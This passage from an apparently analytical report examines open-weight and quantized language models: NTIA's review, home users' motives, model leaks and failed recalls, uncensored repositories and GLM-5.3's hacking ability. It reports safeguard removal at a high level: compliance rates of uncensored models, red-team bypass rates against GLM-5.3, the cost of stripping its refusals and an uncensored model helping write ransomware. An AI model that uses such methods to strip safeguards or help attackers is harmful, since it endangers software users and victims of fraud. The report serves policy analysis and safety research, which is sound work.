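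NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) found too little evidence to justify restrictions on open-weight models or to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, compare them with set thresholds and keep the power to restrict later models. It admitted that the government didn't yet have the capacity to do this for many of the risks.

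The agency adopted the idea of marginal risk but warned that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another. However, it also compared future models with those already public. This is a problem because each release in a series might add only a little risk while the series as a whole adds a lot.

NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It did find added risk from sexual images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. It expected open weights to help safety research and companies building products on existing models, but thought open weights were unlikely to change competition among developers of the most advanced models.

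NTIA hardly discussed home computers. It noted that users could run models on a local machine, that quantization was a way to adapt a model and save money, and that a personal computer was enough to make a deepfake video. It also said large models were more likely to run in commercial data centers, which affects how well takedown requests work. Quantization makes large models less dependent on data centers, since a 4-bit copy of the largest Llama 2 fits on a well-equipped desktop.

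NTIA's review excluded most models that fit on an ordinary laptop, including Mistral 7B and the smallest Llama 2, because the executive order covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. NTIA called the cutoff a limitation and pointed out that Meta's newer Llama 3 8B, also below the cutoff, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. The review's conclusion is therefore only indirect evidence about the models that most home users ran.

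### Why people ran models at home

r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models locally, offers more direct evidence of what users wanted. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, picked heavily discussed threads on relevant topics, and analyzed 134 posts and 2,270 comments by hand.

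Many users gave the reasons for running models locally that defenders of open weights had predicted. One complained that unannounced changes to a hosted model had broken their work. Another used models in therapy and needed to keep patients' information private. A third calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Users also valued being able to experiment without adding to a bill.

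Others wanted uncensored models for uses ranging from horror stories to erotic role-play. They saw the ability to remove safeguards as a benefit and thought bad actors would exist whatever models were available. Some even welcomed the fact that released weights could not be recalled. They believed companies were releasing weights partly to make future regulation pointless.

The main deterrents were complicated software and weaker performance, especially in languages other than English. The savings also depended on how much someone used the hardware. One user estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to cost less than OpenAI's service.

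These are the views of enthusiasts in popular threads, and a single researcher coded them, so they don't measure how common each motive was among all users, but they do show that privacy and stability mattered to people who ran local models, alongside the wish to avoid safeguards. The threads also show volunteers building on each other's work. When the creator of the WizardVicunaLM model couldn't afford to train larger versions, other members donated computing power, trained several sizes and shared quantized copies.

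### Research with quantized files

Some academics used TheBloke's files. In *Sign of the Times*, Phelps, Pickard and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models understand idioms. They wanted other researchers to be able to use the results, so they chose local models that could run on a computer with 32 GB of memory and a 12 GB graphics card. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, they used TheBloke's 5-bit files and llama.cpp.

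Two of the tests, SemEval and MAGPIE, required a model to decide whether a phrase was literal or idiomatic. The third, FLUTE, required it to decide whether one sentence followed from another. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | SemEval | FLUTE | MAGPIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.636 | 0.936 | 0.896 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.645 | 0.820 | 0.559 |
| CapybaraHermes (Mistral 7B), 5-bit | 0.539 | 0.812 | 0.587 |
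| Llama 2 13B Chat, 5-bit | 0.505 | 0.602 | 0.483 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, 5-bit | 0.479 | 0.373 | 0.314 |
| Best specialized system | 0.890 | 0.952 | 0.955 |

CapybaraHermes, one of the last models Jobbins uploaded, roughly matched GPT-3.5 Turbo on two of the three tests. The Llama 2 models did much worse. Phelps and colleagues didn't test the uncompressed originals, so their results can't separate the effects of quantization from those of model size or training. Kurt's later measurements suggest that 5-bit compression explains little of the gap. The study supports a modest version of the research argument, which is that people without a data center could run a publishable comparison of models, at least when they needed only the models' answers.

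Quantized files can also mislead researchers. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running local models, on 164 programming tasks. Seven files, or 2.3%, solved no more than six tasks, although higher-bit versions of the same models worked. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit copies of models with at most 4 billion parameters, and all were newer than anything Jobbins published. Of 22 popular files from volunteers on Hugging Face, 20 worked properly.

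The faulty files ran at normal speed but produced useless text, and nothing in the libraries or the files showed whether anyone had tested them. An earlier study had attributed one such model's score of zero to its low number of bits. Patodiya showed that this was only part of the explanation. An importance matrix, which bartowski and mradermacher also use, estimates which weights matter most. With one, three versions of the same model went from solving no tasks to solving between 76 and 113, with no increase in bits.

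Patodiya needed the original weights to find the cause of the failures. Quantizing five of the failed models again produced exactly the same weights as in the published files, which ruled out damaged files and suggested that the quantization method was at fault. Anyone measuring how quantization changes a model also needs the original weights.

Fine-tuning usually needs higher precision too, because it changes weights by very small amounts. In the 4-bit example earlier, neighboring levels were 0.020 apart, so rounding would usually erase a change of 0.001. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the 4-bit weights fixed and training a small set of additional weights at higher precision.

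Kapoor and colleagues argue that several kinds of research into how models work and how to make them safe require access to the weights. Researchers can do some of this work on a quantized copy, but they have to check their results on the original model before drawing conclusions about it. The results may also help people who want to remove safeguards. Lee and colleagues cite one 2024 paper both as useful safety research and as a way to stop a model from refusing requests. The paper describes how a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its internal activity.

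Researchers can't answer some questions from a model's weights alone, at any precision. To learn whether a model amplifies bias in its training data, or whether it saw the answers to a test during training, they need the training data, which few developers of open-weight models publish.

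## What the evidence shows about recall and misuse

Both sides of the dispute agreed that a developer can't take back weights once people have copies. Two incidents in early 2024 show how copies spread, and quantization played only a small part in either.

### Miqu and WizardLM 2

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model to Hugging Face without naming its developer. The same day, an anonymous user posted a link to it on the forum 4chan. VentureBeat reported that the model came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark and used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Some people guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

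Within days, Arthur Mensch confirmed that an employee of one of Mistral's early customers had leaked the model. Mistral had trained it from Llama 2 so it could start working with a few companies. The leaked copy was quantized and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a file but doesn't prevent copying.

By then someone had already published an "unquantized" version. Converting a file back to higher precision can't restore what rounding removed. In the earlier 4-bit example, a weight of 0.113 became 0.120, and a 16-bit file made from that copy would still contain 0.120. But the conversion makes a model easier to modify, because most fine-tuning tools expect 16-bit weights. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, thought fine-tuned versions might beat GPT-4 "pretty soon". A company that gives customers only a quantized copy therefore gets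 little protection if the copy leaks.

Quantization probably made this leak more convenient, because a 4-bit copy of a model this size takes about 40 GB instead of 140 GB. It wasn't necessary, though, since Meta's first LLaMA models had leaked at full size the year before.

Miqu also doesn't show whether a model can be recalled, because Mistral didn't try to recall it. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", and the files were still there when VentureBeat published its article.

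Microsoft tried to recall a model in April 2024. Its researchers released WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" the company's required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model, and they re-uploaded it to Hugging Face and GitHub. The outlet concluded that nobody could now remove it from the internet.

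The people who restored WizardLM 2 needed only the files Microsoft had published, so the recall would have failed even without quantization. Jobbins had no visible part in the restoration, since TheBloke's newest uploads date from January. Smaller, quantized copies would have let more people store and run the model, but a few full-size copies were enough to preserve it.

### Limiting a model's reach

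Microsoft could not erase WizardLM 2, but a company or website can still reduce how many people use a model. When Hugging Face deletes a repository, people who already have the files keep them, but someone who would have found the model by browsing the site may never come across it or may settle for another one.

Downloads of uncensored models are concentrated enough for a recall to have some effect. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", and by 9 September 2025 had found 8,608 repositories belonging to 1,303 accounts. Of the tracked downloads, 60.6% came from five accounts and 85.8% from twenty. One account, mradermacher, supplied 21.5%. TheBloke was still among the top twenty, more than a year and a half after his last uploads.

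Hugging Face could disrupt most of these downloads by acting against a handful of accounts. The disruption might not last, because repackaging a model takes little skill and other volunteers quickly took over when Jobbins stopped. The site would have to keep removing new copies. Commercial hosting services already offer few uncensored models. Sokhansanj found one among 529 models on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models run by many companies.

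These limits would help more against some kinds of misuse than others. Making a model harder to find could reduce harassment by people who act on impulse and won't search for long. It would do much less against someone planning a serious attack, who needs only one copy and has a reason to look for it.

### What uncensored models will answer

Sokhansanj also tested how well the modifications worked. He put 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones, all small enough to run on high-end consumer hardware. The prompts covered subjects such as fraud, criminal instructions and election disinformation, and nearly all were plain requests with no attempt to trick the model. GPT-5 judged the answers. Its judgments of whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of a sample of 300.

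The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One unmodified model, a small DeepSeek release, complied with 39%, and the other four averaged about 14%. The gap was especially wide for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, where compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

These figures show that people can remove safeguards effectively, but they don't measure danger or marginal risk. Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance and recorded whether a model cooperated, not whether its advice would work. Some prompts tested rules specific to the European Union or China, including Chinese rules on social stability, so a compliant answer could be illegal in one place and unremarkable in another.

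### How many downloads are quantized

Sokhansanj found that quantized copies made up 47.5% of uncensored model repositories but only 10.1% of tracked downloads. If quantization were the main route to misuse, one might expect quantized copies to account for most of those downloads.

Both numbers are uncertain. Sokhansanj inferred precision from names, tags and other labels without checking the weights, and counted models with no such label as full precision. The share of repositories is probably too low, because at least 53.5% contained GGUF files, which nearly always hold quantized weights, and other repositories used GPTQ or AWQ. If the labels missed many quantized copies, the download share is also too low.

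Downloads also don't correspond to users. A person who keeps a GGUF file on a laptop may download it once and use it for a year, while someone who rents a new server for each job may add a download of the full-size model every time. People can also download a full-size model and quantize it themselves. The 10.1% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of actual use that involved quantized copies.

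The sizes of the models are better evidence of what quantization added. The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, and the most common repository size was 15.8 GB, which is the size of such a model at 16 bits. Many people with a good gaming graphics card could run these models without compression. Quantization helped people with ordinary laptops and people who wanted to run models too large for their card.

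The total was also modest by Hugging Face's standards. The uncensored models together had about 43.1 million tracked downloads, compared with 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single popular model from Alibaba. Nearly a tenth of the repositories had no download count, and the search missed any modified model whose page didn't use one of the search terms. The search may also have included some models that nobody meant to uncensor, because "roleplay" was one of the terms.

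### Whether quantization weakens refusals

Quantization could also weaken safeguards by accident. Safety training often makes small changes to many weights, and rounding alters weights regardless of what they do. If the rounding errors disturbed the model's refusals, a quantized copy would be less safe than the original even though nobody had tried to uncensor it.

Sokhansanj found no systematic relationship between the number of bits and compliance with unsafe requests. The second most compliant model was a 5-bit GGUF copy, but full-precision models also ranked high. Parameter count didn't predict compliance either. A model with about 14 billion parameters came sixth, ahead of many larger ones.

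This is only weak evidence that quantization leaves refusals intact. The models came from different developers, and different people had modified them in different ways, which could easily hide a small effect of quantization. A better test would give one unmodified model the same prompts before and after quantization, as Kurt did when testing mathematics and general knowledge.

The answer matters more for ordinary users than for people seeking a model without limits, who can choose an uncensored one at whatever precision suits their hardware. A school that installs a quantized copy, for example, may assume it is as cautious as the version the developer tested.

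### Reported harms

The best-documented harms from locally run AI come from image generators, which are a different kind of model from the ones Jobbins compressed. Sokhansanj notes that people routinely use image generators to make fraudulent deepfakes and pornography. He left them out of his survey partly because they have far fewer parameters, which makes them easier to run and modify at home. Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA had also found the clearest added risk in sexual images made without consent.

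Some of the evidence on language models comes from demonstrations. Sokhansanj cites a team that used an uncensored model to write basic ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The team then improved it with a more capable model that still had safeguards. A weak local model could thus help with the one step that a stronger model would refuse. The demonstration shows that the method is feasible, but not how often criminals use it.

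Real cases of misuse are hard to count. A company that hosts a model can search its records for abuse and publish what it finds, but nobody has such records for a private computer. A fraudulent email also rarely reveals which model wrote it, if any did. A shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that local language models do little harm, and no evidence that they do a lot.

### GLM-5.3

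By 2026, open-weight models were much better at attacking computer systems than the ones Seger and colleagues considered in 2023. The strongest example is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (called Z.ai abroad).

Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. This resembled the staged release that Seger and colleagues had recommended, but it was brief. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

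A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. They got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, and added that it could help defenders.

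The blogger Vonk, who usually argues for local models, summarized one of the tests in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026). GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability, did so in 56. Vonk pointed out that Anthropic profits from keeping its weights private and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor.

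Government evaluators, who don't sell models, reached broadly similar conclusions about the trend. Vonk reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute described the gap as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities became available without the same safeguards.

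The marginal risk is higher than it was for Llama 2 because GLM-5.3 can do skilled work that a web search can't, and the closed models with similar skills either refuse to help attackers or are available only to vetted users. This risk should shrink as defenders fix the flaws that these models find. Fasano and colleagues reported that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

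Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that on 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to the model and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. His finding counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but less than six weeks had passed since the release. Victims may take months to discover an attack and may never learn which model the attacker used.

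### Whether the strongest models fit at home

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the largest Llama 2. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights, about 40 billion, for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because any of the weights may be needed for the next token.

NVIDIA's own 4-bit copy takes about 464 GB. The graphics processor in each workstation has only 252 GB of memory, so NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn’t Enough* (2026) explains how to run the copy on two linked workstations. Cornelißen gives 217 GB as the minimum for running the model, or about 2.3 bits per weight.

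Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters. Unsloth, a company that makes quantized copies of models, lists the model's memory requirements in its guide *GLM-5.3-Flash*. The table compares both models with the largest Llama 2.

| Model | Precision | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 4-bit (Q4_0) | 41 GB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1-bit | 100 GB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3-bit | 128–150 GB |
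| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4-bit | 162–210 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | about 2.3 bits | 217 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 4-bit | 464 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 16-bit | about 1,500 GB |

None of the GLM models fits on an ordinary home computer. The 3-bit copy of Flash can run on an expensive Mac with 128 GB of memory. By Unsloth's own measure, that copy retains 87% of the original's accuracy, and the 1-bit copy retains 71%.

Even so, Flash is the model for which quantization could matter most. Vonk reports that in one of Anthropic's sessions, Flash turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. A 3-bit copy may not be able to do the same, because such an attack takes many steps and aggressive compression can damage long chains of reasoning, as Kurt noted.

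### Rented computers

Most people would need to rent hardware to run the full GLM-5.3. Vonk describes the barrier to misuse as "a rental bill", and the bill is small. Data-center graphics cards commonly have 80 GB of memory, so eight of them can hold the 4-bit copy with room for the cache. At $2 an hour per card, the rate Seger and colleagues used in 2023, renting all eight would cost $16 an hour.

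Quantization also lowers this cost, which may be its main effect for the largest models of 2026. At 16 bits, the weights alone would fill 19 cards.

Removing the safeguards costs more than running the model for a day, but a small group could afford it. Vonk reports that Anthropic's researchers used about 2,200 hours of graphics-card time to remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals, at a cost of roughly $4,400, and that they estimated an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Most users wouldn't have to pay for this, because modified versions were online within days of the release.

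Renting computers gives governments a point of control that they wouldn't have over home computers without the monitoring Howard warned about. A government could require rental companies to verify their customers' identities, keep records, respond to reports of abuse and close accounts, all without the cooperation of the company that published the model.

How much control a company has depends on what it sells. A service that runs the model itself receives every request and can screen for attacks. A company that rents out an empty server usually sees only how much computing the customer uses, so work on a browser attack may look much like ordinary programming. Closer inspection would catch more abuse, but it would take away the privacy that a hospital or law firm might want. Criminals could still pay with stolen cards or rent from companies in countries with weaker rules.

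This point of control may also weaken as smaller models improve. According to Unsloth, GLM-5.3-Flash outperforms GLM-5.2, which only months earlier was the most cyber-capable open-weight model AISI had tested. If later models have the same abilities with fewer weights, quantization could let them run on home computers, and users would not need a rental company that could refuse them.
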